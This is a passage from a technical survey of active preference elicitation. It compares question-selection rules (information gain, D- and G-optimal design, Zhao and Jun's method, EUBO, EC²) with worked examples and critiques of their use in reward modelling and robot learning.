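2. If it separates a swap at the top but not the same swap at the bottom, it must separate all three swaps at the top. Only the full menu can do the first job, and that menu separates every swap at the top.

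The aim "is a best?" fails the second part. It requires separating abc from bac but not cab from cba, so the learner must use the full menu, which also separates bca from cba.

A learner that needs the full ranking unless a is best passes both parts, since the only line inside a type is abc – acb. It needs the pair a and b to separate cab from cba, and the pair a and c to separate bac from bca. It also needs the full menu to separate bca from cba without separating abc from acb. These three menus identify the types exactly, and any other set that does so must contain them.

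Kumar proves that such a smallest set exists, and is unique, for any number of options whenever exact identification is possible. It is therefore the least burdensome set to ask, as long as adding a menu never reduces the burden. Azrieli and colleagues had already shown that the set exists, and Kumar adds a way to construct it from the lines between types. If exact identification is impossible, there may be no unique best substitute. For example, the full menu and the two pairs are both minimal ways to find out whether a is best, but each reveals something the other does not.

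With four or more options, the graph also contains squares, which arise when two swaps involve separate pairs. A menu that separates the two rankings on one side of a square also separates the two on the opposite side, so if the first two belong to different types, the other two must as well. The hexagons also affect one another, because a menu that one hexagon forces may separate rankings on another. Each type must also be connected, meaning that any ranking in it can be turned into any other by swapping neighbouring options without leaving the type. For example, no set of menus could put abc and cba in one type and the other four rankings of a, b and c in another.

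The test is hard to run on large problems because the number of rankings grows quickly. For aims that treat all options alike, a general argument can replace the search. Kumar considers a survey that seeks an unranked shortlist of acceptable products, meaning those the respondent would rather have than nothing. The shortlist must include every product the respondent prefers to one already on it, and can be empty only if no product is acceptable. Only two shortlist rules that meet these conditions are exactly identifiable. One selects the favourite, using a single menu of all the products and "nothing". The other selects every acceptable product, by pairing each product with "nothing". Asking for the best two of three or more products always reveals something beyond the shortlist.

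For Payró and Piermont's learner, extra information never lowers a question's score, so exact identification matters only when there is a separate reason to learn less, such as saving the respondent's time or protecting their privacy. Azrieli and colleagues describe an experimenter who wants to know whether a subject's preferences satisfy some axiom and pays for every bit learned. Her ideal experiment would sort subjects into at most two types. But menus can divide subjects into exactly two types only by offering a choice between two options, and most axioms can't be tested with a single choice. She therefore has to settle for an experiment in which she pays for some information she doesn't want.

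### Unknowns that mislead information gain

All the results about menus assume error-free answers. When something other than the respondent's preferences influences their answers, a learner can choose questions badly even if it counts only information about the type. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) shows how this can happen when the influence persists across answers.

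His theorem covers any number of types. With two types, it can describe a choice between two formats for asking which of two replies is better. In format 1, respondents always pick the better reply, except for the 1% who misread the instructions and always pick the worse one. In format 2, nobody misreads the instructions, but everyone picks the worse reply at random 5% of the time. Each reply is equally likely to be the better one.

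Format 1 provides 0.92 bits about the preference and format 2 provides 0.71, so format 1 ranks higher on information gain. The gap widens to 1 bit against 0.71 if we also count information about whether the respondent misread the instructions.

Fotias scores an experiment differently. After the answer, the learner reports a set of types that could be the true one. It may leave out the true type at most a fraction α of the time, and the score is the smallest average size of set that meets this limit. Smaller is better, and 1 means that the learner can always name a single type. The limit can apply to every respondent separately, to the average respondent, or to the average over the worst-served fraction δ of respondents. With α at 5%, his formulas give these average sizes:

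| Where the 5% limit applies | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To every respondent | 1.9 | 1 |
| On average over the worst-served tenth | 1.5 | 1 |
| On average over all respondents | 1 | 1 |

If the limit applies to every respondent, format 1 is almost useless. People who misread the instructions give the same answers as people with the opposite preference, so the learner can rarely rule out either preference. In format 2, naming the chosen reply is wrong 5% of the time for everyone, which is just within the limit. The gap can grow in proportion to the number of types. In Fotias's illustration with four types, the sizes are 3.8 and 1.

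The learner could instead judge each format by how much information it provides in the worst case, taking each kind of respondent separately. This also fails, because Format 1 provides a full bit about someone who misread the instructions if the learner knows they did and reverses the answer.

The reversal depends on how much weight the learner gives to rare respondents. If 1% of respondents misread the instructions, they make up 10% of the worst-served tenth, so naming the chosen reply under format 1 would be wrong 10% of the time in that group. In the worst-served fifth, it would be wrong 5% of the time, and the two formats tie. A developer who cares only about the average should prefer format 1, because it is wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%.

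Part of the problem is that information gain is calculated for a single answer. If the learner asks the same person three times in format 1, a person who misread the instructions gives the same wrong answer each time, so the three answers together still provide only 0.92 bits. Mistakes in format 2 are independent, so three answers together provide 0.96 bits. Information gain calculated for all three answers is therefore higher for format 2.

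No choice of identification index reproduces Fotias's score in general, because the score violates Payró and Piermont's expected-utility axiom. Suppose an experiment reveals which of two types is true 90% of the time and reveals nothing otherwise. The learner can toss a coin in the uninformative cases and be wrong only 5% of the time overall, so the experiment scores 1, the same as if it always revealed the type. An experiment that never reveals anything scores 1.9. Under the axiom, the first experiment would therefore score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.9, or 1.09. The score does respect Blackwell's ordering of experiments, as long as the same procedure simulates the less useful experiment for every type and every kind of respondent.

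Fotias tested the approach on simulated oil reservoirs and a chemical reaction, not on people's preferences. In two of the reservoir problems, his score and information gain led to different choices of experiment. Protecting rare cases also takes a lot of data. To confirm with 95% confidence that it misjudges at most 5% of the worst-served tenth of respondents, a learner that makes no assumptions about them needs a sample of about 600 people, even if it misjudges nobody in the sample. Asking the same people more questions does not reduce that number, because it reveals no new kinds of respondent.

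## Rules aimed at predictions, behaviour or decisions instead of parameters

A developer might only need to predict which of two replies people prefer, or to choose one option on someone's behalf. Several rules score questions by how much the answers help with goals like these, instead of by what the answers reveal about the utility function's parameters, such as the weights on a reply's features. Expected identification value covers only some of these rules.

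### D-optimal and G-optimal design

When utility is a weighted sum of features, an answer reveals most about the weights if the two options differ a lot and the respondent could easily have picked either. The information matrix adds up these contributions:

H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The sum runs over the answered queries. The vector z lists the differences between the two options' features, zzᵀ is the table of products of its entries, and p is the predicted probability of either option. The inverse of H approximates the learner's remaining uncertainty about the weights, and zᵀH⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted utility gap between the two options in a pair.

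D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted gap in the pool. Learners often apply these designs one question at a time. An answer multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z, so a D-optimal learner asks about the pair that makes this factor largest. A G-optimal learner asks about the pair whose predicted gap has the largest variance.

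Neither rule uses the sign of a predicted gap. The estimate affects H only through p(1 − p), which is the same for a gap of 2 in favour of either option. Neither rule includes a test of whether the confidence interval around the gap contains zero.

D-optimality's identification index is information gain, the fall in entropy about the utility function. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its covariance determinant, plus a constant, so a D-optimal learner approximately maximises this gain.

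No index reproduces G-optimality, which aims to minimise the largest variance. Suppose four utility functions are equally likely. Two of them set the gap in pair 1 at 1 and −1 and make pair 2 a tie, and the other two swap the pairs. The gap in each pair has a variance of ½. If an answer reveals which pair is the tie, the gap in the other pair has a variance of 1. The largest variance doubles whatever the answer is, so the information appears harmful, which is impossible under any admissible index.

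Averaging the variance over all the pairs solves this problem, because new information never raises the average variance in expectation. A learner can also average over only the quantities it will use. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) describes this goal-oriented design as an extension of G-optimality and related criteria, and traces the idea to Bernardo's 1979 paper.

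### Getting every preference the right way round

Zhao and Jun want a reward model to rank every pair correctly, and they reject the common alternative of judging it by how good its top choice is. A model that picks the best of three replies can still rank the other two in the wrong order, and they think alignment training needs the finer distinctions.

For their goal, a pair is settled once its confidence interval excludes zero. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the number a pair needs is proportional to its variance divided by the square of its gap. If λ is the share of questions that goes to each pair and θ is the vector of true weights, the best design achieves

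ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²

where H(λ) is the information matrix for an average question under those shares. Without the denominator, and with every answer counting equally in H, this would be G-optimality. Dividing by the squared gap moves questions towards pairs that are close to a tie.

The learner doesn't know the true gaps, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm works in rounds:

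1. A warm-up asks a G-optimal set of questions and fits a first model.
2. Each round chooses the shares that bring the remaining pairs' intervals down to a target precision, and asks those questions.
3. The learner drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds the target, then halves the target for the next round.
4. When no pairs remain, it asks all the questions from the rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers.

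The repetition in step 4 is there because the confidence bound doesn't hold when earlier answers influenced the choice of questions.

Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ*, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method with the same guarantee can do much better when the true gaps are moderate. Their comparison loosens by a factor of 1.2 if the largest gap is 2 and by a factor of 19 if it is 5.

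The guarantee has little practical use at ordinary budgets. By their formula, the warm-up alone would take more than three million labels for 100 pairs with 15 features, while the version they tested on a problem of that size used 75.

They also offer a much simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the highest value of

D − |predicted gap|

where D is the distance from the estimate to either end of its confidence interval. This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Uncertainty sampling with a single fitted model picks the smallest predicted gap, so Zhao and Jun keep that criterion and add the confidence width to it. If all the intervals were equally wide, the two rules would ask the same question.

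The rules differ on these three pairs (each rule's choice is in bold):

| Pair | Predicted gap (uncertainty sampling) | D (G-optimal) | p(1 − p)D² (D-optimal) | D minus predicted gap (Zhao and Jun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | **2.0** | **0.18** | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | **0.6** |
| C | **0.1** | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Pair A has the widest interval, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the preference is already clear. Pair C is the closest to a tie, but the learner has already measured it quite precisely. The learner is most uncertain about which option is better in Pair B.

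Zhao and Jun prove that this can save a lot of labels. In their example there are d pairs, each depending on its own feature. The gap is a small number ε in one pair and 1 in all the others. A G-optimal learner spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets the roughly 1/ε² questions that only the hardest one needs, for a total of about d/ε². Their rule stops asking about a pair once it is settled and needs about d + 1/ε² questions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, with 15 pairs and ε = 0.1 the G-optimal learner needs 1,500 questions and their rule needs 115, about 100 of them for the hardest pair.

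### Zhao and Jun's experiments

The first test used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. A frozen language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, turned the replies into features. The learner fitted a weighted sum of these features and chose questions in batches of 50. Zhao and Jun averaged the results over 50 runs and compared their simple rule with five others: random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, a G-optimal method called APO, and selective sampling, which takes the first pair it finds whose preference is still in doubt.

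Their rule consistently predicted held-out preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually reached comparable accuracy. One would expect this from a score that combines the two criteria. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design not using the labels, but the formula they print for it uses them through p(1 − p). Uncertainty sampling also caught up in the later stages on another data set, Nectar.

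They then checked whether the reward models were better at choosing replies. Each model picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored the picks. Zhao and Jun's rule did better than all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets. The advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves a language model trained on it.

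The synthetic test used the round-based algorithm on 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with gaps of 0.61 to 1, and 40 were hard, with gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09. The hard pairs all depended on the same combination of features. The score was the percentage of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty. The algorithm beat all five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept asking about the hard pairs and learned little about the other features.

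Uncertainty sampling lost by that much partly because of the scoring. A learner got no credit for predicting an easy pair correctly if its interval for that pair was still wide, so uncertainty sampling may have had more preferences right than it got credit for. The budgets of 100 to 200 labels per pair are also unrealistically large, but they had to be because the hard pairs are so close to ties.

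Zhao and Jun's goal has a corresponding identification index, in which the type is the full list of which option wins in each pair, and the value of an answer is how much it reduces entropy about that list. If respondents never made mistakes, each answer would give one entry in the list, and the learner would ask the same questions as under uncertainty sampling.

No index produces their score, though. If the learner already knows the exact gap in a pair, asking about it reveals nothing about utility, so any index gives the question a value of zero. The score is 0 for a known tie but −3 for a known gap of 3. Setting negative scores to zero would fix this case, but the score would still depend only on the pair's own interval, while an index also reflects what an answer reveals about other pairs.

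### Learning how someone wants a robot to behave

Ellis and colleagues argue that choosing questions by information gain wastes some of them, because many different parameters lead to the same behaviour. Some parameters matter only in a few situations, yet they contribute to entropy as much as any other. An earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues avoids this by asking the respondent to compare the best behaviours under two plausible reward functions that rank behaviours very differently. This rule requires computing the best behaviour for any reward function, which is often impractical.

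Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply an alignment measure f(u, u′), which is high when the reward functions u and u′ are similar in the ways that matter. The learner would like its estimate to align with the true reward function. It doesn't know the true one, so it asks the question after which two random draws from its own beliefs should align best:

score = Σ over answers q of E[P(q | u) P(q | u′) f(u, u′)] / P(q)

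Here u and u′ are independent draws from the learner's current beliefs. The formula needs no new sample for each possible answer, so the learner can score every candidate query with the same draws. Information gain is a special case if f is also allowed to depend on the learner's beliefs after the answer.

The simplest measure is 1 if u and u′ belong to the same type and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the learner wants to know only whether a is the favourite and assigns this a probability of 70%, so two draws belong to the same type 58% of the time. Asking about b and c doesn't change this figure, while asking about a and b raises it to 91% on average. The rule therefore picks the question about a and b, whereas uncertainty sampling picked the one about b and c.

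The corresponding index is the rise in average alignment:

τ(W) = E[f(u, u′) | both in W] − E[f(u, u′)]

Whether the index is admissible depends on f. Ellis and colleagues use three measures. One is the negative of the straight-line distance between the choice probabilities that two reward functions give over a fixed set of behaviours. Another uses EPIC, a distance that ignores differences such as potential shaping. Both give admissible indices because, for distances of this kind, information never increases the expected distance between two draws.

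The remaining measure, log-likelihood, scores how well each reward function predicts the choices that the other implies. Information can lower its average, which no admissible index can reproduce. Suppose the utility gap in the only pair that matters is 0.1 with probability one-half, and 10 or −0.1 with probability one-quarter each. The average alignment is −2.28. If an answer to some other question reveals whether the gap is 0.1, the average falls to −3.49, because half the time the learner is left with two possibilities that imply opposite choices, one of them with near certainty.

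The log-likelihood rule nevertheless did well in all three experiments. Each one trained a reward function in one setting and tested it in another:

- In a synthetic problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the test setting. Log-likelihood and choice probabilities both beat information gain, and each rule did best on its own measure.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions showed one make of arm and the test used another. All three rules beat information gain on all three measures.
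- A text task learned views on writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and tested them on a philosophy forum. The log-likelihood rule eventually won even on the choice-probability measure, perhaps because the learner plans only one question ahead.

The improvement over information gain reached 85%. However, the alignment measures used examples from the test setting and information gain did not, so part of the improvement comes from knowing where the reward function would be used. All the respondents were simulated, and about 95% of their answers matched their true preferences.

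### Better beliefs with the same index

A learner can also ask more useful questions without changing what it values. Expected identification value multiplies the index by probabilities, which can be wrong. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that watches a person demonstrate a task before asking anything. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it gets to a person. The robot may conclude that closeness to people doesn't matter, and then has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

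The robot first sorts the features into three groups, using a method from the team's earlier work. Features that the demonstrations handled consistently are well taught, and those they neglected are underspecified. A language model identifies the features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the underspecified ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, which leads it to ask about the underspecified features because most of its uncertainty is now about them.

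Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated kitchen and desk tasks, covering every way to neglect one or two of four features. The corrected beliefs raised the true reward of the robot's top-ranked behaviours by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain from uncorrected beliefs. The largest increase was 30.8%, after four questions.

In one comparison, a robot that kept its uncorrected beliefs but counted only information about the underspecified features learned more slowly than the robot with corrected beliefs. The learner predicts the value of an answer from its own beliefs, so even with the right index, if it is confidently wrong about a feature, it predicts that questions about that feature will reveal little.

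The robot can also tell the respondent which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people, who had ten questions per task, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what the robot's goals should be and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot misjudges which features people neglect. In simulations, explanations sometimes did harm after the first few questions, because the answers no longer showed how to balance the neglected feature against the others.

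The model of how people answer can be wrong too. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that people find it hard to compare options that are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. They represent the respondent's ideal as a point among the options, and the noise in each judgement grows with the squared distance from that point. For example, the ideal might lie 1 unit from the midpoint between two options, towards one of them. With a noise setting of 0.5, the respondent then picks the closer option 63% of the time if each option is 0.1 from the midpoint, 88% if it is 1 away, and 63% again if it is 10 away. Under a standard model based on the difference in squared distances, the last comparison would be the easiest.

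Info-Synth's index is still information gain about the ideal point, measured as the usual fall in entropy. It constructs each query instead of searching a pool, placing the two options on either side of the current estimate, at a moderate distance along the direction of greatest uncertainty. If the learner has to use existing options, it shortlists pairs close to the constructed query and computes the information gain only for those. On summaries of Reddit posts, for one randomly selected user, this predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

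### Questions that improve a decision

Suppose the learner will eventually choose one option for the respondent. The decision index then applies, with the respondent's own utility as the payoff, and the expected identification value of a question is

V = Σ P(q) max E[u(x) | q] − max E[u(x)]

Here x ranges over the available options and q over the possible answers. This value takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to find the best option again for every possible answer to every candidate question.

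Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier found a shortcut in 2010: the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend from. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) uses the same idea for pairs. It scores a pair by the expected utility of whichever option is better,

EUBO = E[max{u(y₁), u(y₂)}]

and proves that, if respondents make no mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest V. The argument is short:

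1. After asking about y₁ and y₂, the learner can always choose whichever one the respondent picked. The choice it makes after the answer is therefore worth at least the pair's EUBO on average.
2. Now take any pair, and suppose the learner would choose x₁ after one answer and x₂ after the other. The better of x₁ and x₂ is worth at least as much in every case, so the learner's choice is worth no more on average than the EUBO of x₁ and x₂.
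3. No question can therefore do better than the highest EUBO, and the pair that has it achieves that value.

The proof requires every option in a question to be one the learner could finally choose. The result weakens only slightly when the respondent makes mistakes. Under Bradley–Terry, the respondent's pick falls short of the better option, on average, by the utility gap between the two options times the chance of a mistake. This product is never more than 0.28, so the pair with the highest EUBO is worth at most 0.28 less than the best question.

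An example with four options shows how this differs from reducing uncertainty. Option a is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, b is worth 6, c is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and d is worth 1.5. Without asking a question, the learner would choose b.

| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Value for the decision | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b? | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| a or c? | 1 | 2 | 5.75 |
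| b or c? | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| c or d? | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |

Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the question about c and d from the question about a and b, although nobody would choose c or d whatever the answer. EUBO correctly picks a and b. But it ranks "b or c?", whose answer is certain, above "a or c?", which is as valuable as any question in the table. So no index reproduces EUBO's ranking of all the questions, and EUBO agrees with the decision index only about which question is best.

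In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend the rule to larger menus and prove a similar bound for respondents who make mistakes. They measure success by simple regret, or how much worse the learner's final choice is than the best option. They prove that, under regularity conditions, their rule's regret shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. With expected improvement, a popular rule borrowed from ordinary optimisation, regret may never shrink to zero. Their rule also beat the best existing rules in many of their tests.

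Zhao and Jun's objection applies here, since a learner that asks only about the top few options may never find out how the others rank. That is fine for recommending one option, but it is a problem for a reward model used to train a language model, because many of the replies it scores during training will be mediocre.

In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) choose the experiment that leads to the lowest expected cost of a later decision, which must satisfy safety limits despite the remaining uncertainty. They prove that if the limits depend only on certain combinations of the parameters, reducing uncertainty about anything else leaves their score for choosing experiments locally unchanged.

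The tests used physical and medical problems, not preferences. For a single measurement during an epidemic, information gain was highest on day 5, but the cost of the resulting quarantine policy was lowest when the measurement was taken between about day 7 and day 11. In a drug-dosing problem, information gain was highest at hour 17. Measuring at any time from about hour 15 to hour 23 gave nearly the lowest dose, so maximising information gain worked well there, even though it is not designed to minimise the dose.

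The decision index covers this method only if the payoff includes the harm from breaking a safety limit. In one version, the decision only has to be safe with 90% probability. Suppose one treatment costs 1 and is safe with 95% probability, while another costs 10 and is always safe. Without further information, the learner uses the cheap treatment and pays 1. If it could find out whether the cheap treatment was safe, it would need the expensive one 5% of the time and pay 1.45 on average. The score counts this information as harmful because it ignores the patients whom the cheap treatment would have hurt.

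## Choosing a sequence of questions

The rules so far score each question as if it were the last one the learner will ask. Computer scientists call a learner that works this way greedy. A greedy learner can overlook questions that are useful only in combination.

Suppose the six rankings of a, b and c are equally likely, respondents make no mistakes, and the learner wants to know only whether b is in the middle. That is true of abc and cba, so the probability is one-third. If the learner asks about a and b, picking a leaves abc, acb and cab, while picking b leaves bac, bca and cba. Either way, b is in the middle in one of the three remaining rankings. The other two pairs also leave the probability at one-third. Each pair on its own therefore has zero value under both the index for testing a hypothesis and the index that measures uncertainty about the type.

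Yet asking about a and b and then about b and c always settles the matter, because b is in the middle exactly when it wins one of these comparisons and loses the other. Other plans do worse or better:

| Plan | Chance of settling it within two questions | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| "a or b?", then "b or c?" | 100% | 2 |
| "a or b?", then "a or c?" | 33% | 2.67 |
| "a or c?", then either of the other pairs | 33% | 2.67 |
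| "a, b or c?", then a pair if necessary | 100% | 1.67 |

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) sensibly recommends stopping once further questions are no longer worth the user's effort. But a learner that judges this one pair at a time would stop here before asking anything. If it carried on and broke ties at random, it would need 2.22 questions on average, because a third of the time it would start with a and c. Uncertainty sampling would need 2.44, and it rates the two remaining pairs equally even after the question about a and b.

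Restricting questions to pairs is partly to blame. A choice from all three options gives 0.25 bits about the type on its own, so a greedy learner will offer that choice if it can, and the best plan in the table begins with it.

Planning two questions ahead would also fix the problem in the example. The first plan is worth 0.92 bits over two questions, and the second and third are worth 0.25. But with the 24 million candidate pairs in Asghari and colleagues' set-up, this would require scoring over 10¹⁵ combinations of question, answer and follow-up. Even the best single question can be slow to find. Fukuda and Inoue (2026) use a partly random search for it in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, and show that this is more efficient than a purely random search. Finding the best complete sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves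 every large case in a reasonable time. Most learners therefore still choose questions greedily, despite some loss.

### When greedy questions are nearly optimal

Choosing questions greedily, one at a time, causes limited loss if the learner wants to know the whole utility function and answers contain no errors. The standard greedy method is generalised binary search, which asks the question expected to rule out the most probability. It scores questions the same way as volume removal in robotics, so for pairwise comparisons it asks the same questions as uncertainty sampling over the posterior.

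*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes generalised binary search and information gain as equivalent, but this is true only for questions with two answers. A question with two equally likely answers rules out 50% of the probability mass over hypotheses on average and provides 1 bit. A question with four answers, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, rules out only 48% on average but provides 1.36 bits.

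Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that generalised binary search is never too far from the best sequence. In the strongest version that Golovin and colleagues cite, its average number of questions is at most

ln(1/p_min) + 1

times the minimum, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For six equally likely rankings the factor is 2.8, although in that case the method actually matches the best sequence of pairs, at 2.67 questions. The factor can't be improved much in general, because guaranteeing anything better than a logarithm is NP-hard too.

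For larger problems the bound can be too loose to be useful. With sixteen options and equally likely rankings, the factor is 32. But there are only 120 pairs, and no method can find the full ranking in fewer than 44 questions on average, so even asking about every pair would take at most 2.7 times the minimum.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a more general reason why greedy learners do well. They call a problem adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question cannot rise as answers come in. For example, if the aim is to learn the full ranking, "b or c?" should rule out half of the prior at the start, but only another 22% of the original prior after an answer about a and b. In such a problem, a question that a greedy learner puts off will not be more valuable later.

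The middle-rank problem does not satisfy this condition. In it, the question "b or c?" has an expected identification value of zero at first, but 0.92 bits after an answer about a and b.

The greedy sequence is sometimes exactly optimal. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, prove this for reducing entropy, under certain assumptions about noise, when the learner can construct any options. In the simplest case, if a respondent presses the wrong button 10% of the time, an answer about a pair can provide at most 0.53 bits. A learner that can always construct a pair for which it considers both answers equally likely gets 0.53 bits every time, so planning ahead cannot get it more. The argument is less simple under Bradley–Terry, because the error rate depends on which options the learner chooses.

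A greedy learner with a small budget also needs to consider the questions it will never get to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), which describes a system that predicts a user's preferences on many criteria from a few answers, points out that uncertainty sampling ignores correlations between the criteria. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a 50% chance of a yes, and that nine of them always have the same answer while the tenth is independent. Uncertainty sampling rates all ten equally. But the learner would predict an average of 9.5 criteria correctly after asking about one of the nine, and only 5.5 after asking about the tenth. A learner that scores questions by how much they reveal about the shared cause of the nine answers would ask about one of those first.

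### When only groups of hypotheses matter

The guarantee for generalised binary search applies when a learner needs to identify one hypothesis, but not when it only needs to know which group the hypothesis belongs to. Golovin and colleagues show this with an example that can be adapted to preferences. There are 100 replies, each equally likely to be the respondent's favourite, and the learner wants to know whether the last one is. It can ask "Is this your favourite?" about any reply. Each question is expected to rule out the same amount of probability, so generalised binary search may go through the replies in order and take about 50 questions on average, even though asking about the last reply would have been enough.

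Counting only information about the type solves this problem, since the question about the last reply then scores highest. But the middle-rank example shows that this index can fail too, and the loss can be much greater than a fraction of a question. Golovin and colleagues prove that in some problems with n hypotheses, a learner that greedily maximizes either information about the group or the value of a decision asks on the order of n/log n times the minimum number of questions.

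For example, suppose a learner wants to know whether someone likes their favourite dish spicy, and there are 1,024 possible dishes. The learner can name a dish and ask whether it is the favourite and, if so, whether the person likes it spicy. It can also ask questions that halve the list of dishes, but these give no information about spice. Naming a dish has a 1 in 1,024 chance of revealing the answer, so the greedy learner prefers it to halving the list. It goes through the dishes one by one and needs about 512 questions on average. Ten halving questions would have identified the favourite dish, and an eleventh question, naming that dish, would have revealed whether the person likes it spicy.

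Golovin and colleagues repair this with a rule called equivalence class edge cutting, or EC²:

1. The learner links every pair of hypotheses that belong to different groups. The weight of a link is the product of the two prior probabilities.
2. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.
3. The learner asks the question that should cut the most weight per unit of cost, and repeats this until no links are left.

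In the dish problem, a halving question cuts 75% of the weight and naming a dish cuts 0.3% on average, so the learner starts by halving. In the middle-rank problem, each of the two rankings with b in the middle is linked to each of the four without, which makes eight links. Asking about any pair cuts six of them, so the first question is still a three-way tie, but each pair now has a positive score. After the answer "a over b", two links remain. Asking about b and c cuts both, while asking about a and c cuts 1.33 on average.

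The weight cut is adaptive submodular, and Golovin and colleagues use this to derive a bound of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the minimum cost. This factor is unreliable because in 2017 Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama found a flaw in the proof of the general theorem behind it. The corrected theorem squares the logarithm.

EC² is itself an expected identification value. Its index is the weight of the links that learning W would cut, which is zero for learning nothing and can only grow as W shrinks. In the dish problem, the learner's goal is to find out about spice, but it does far better with an index that also gives credit for learning about other things. A learner that plans only one question ahead may therefore need a different index from the one that describes its goal.

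The drawback is that EC² does not distinguish a question that makes later questions useful from one that never helps. Any even split unrelated to the groups cuts 75% of the weight in either case. In the earlier example, where a had a 70% chance of being the favourite, EC² still selects the right question, because "a or b?" cuts 87.5%. But if the only relevant question cut 28% and there were twenty unrelated even splits, the learner would ask about all twenty first. The bound allows for this, because every irrelevant distinction makes p_min smaller.

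The same scheme can handle mistaken answers. Golovin and colleagues treat the respondent's errors as part of the hypothesis, as the enlarged types did earlier, and group together versions of a theory that differ only in those errors. Often no series of answers could identify the group for certain. In that case, they group the possible complete sets of answers by the decision each would lead to, so the learner can stop once it knows what it would decide after asking every question. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) instead lets the learner stop when a small chance of error remains.

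### A sequence as a single menu

Expected identification value can score a whole sequence of questions as well as a single question. For respondents who rank gambles by expected utility, Payró and Piermont do this by representing an adaptive procedure as one menu with a coarse partition.

For example, the learner asks about a and b, and asks about a and c only if the respondent picks a. Mixing the two menus half and half gives the options a, ½a + ½b, ½a + ½c and ½b + ½c. This is the first menu of Experiment A from earlier. The procedure corresponds to a choice from it as follows:

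| Answers in the procedure | Cell of the single menu | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| a, then a | {a} | abc, acb |
| a, then c | {½a + ½c} | cab |
| b | {½a + ½b, ½b + ½c} | bac, bca, cba |

The last cell holds two options because a learner that stops after "b" never finds out how the respondent would have chosen between a and c. Under the entropy index, the whole procedure is worth 1.46 bits.

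If both first answers lead to a further question, the learner can mix all three menus in equal parts. This gives eight options in four cells, and the two options in each cell differ only in the answer to the follow-up question the learner would not have asked. Payró and Piermont give a different construction, which doesn't work. They mix the first menu with each follow-up menu separately, pool the results, and list two cells that cover only half of the pooled options and would reveal only the first answer. Adding cells would not be enough to fix this. If the respondent prefers an option from the follow-up menu they would not have seen to every option from the one they would have seen, their choice from the pooled menu does not reveal their second answer.

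With the corrected menu, the usual formula scores a plan by the sets it can end with. Asking about a and b, then about b and c, scores 1 for testing whether b is in the middle, although each question alone scores 0. So the theory ranks the plans correctly but provides no shortcut for finding the best one.

The equivalence also assumes that respondents answer each question truthfully. If their answers determine which gambles come next, and they are paid according to one of their choices, they might do better by giving a false answer early on to get more generous offers later.

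### Adaptive questions with human subjects

Most adaptive experiments on people choose questions greedily by information gain, which *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) calls the dominant criterion in the behavioural sciences. Nearly all of them compare this approach with random questions or fixed lists, so they are good evidence that adapting the questions helps but weak evidence about which adaptive rule to use.

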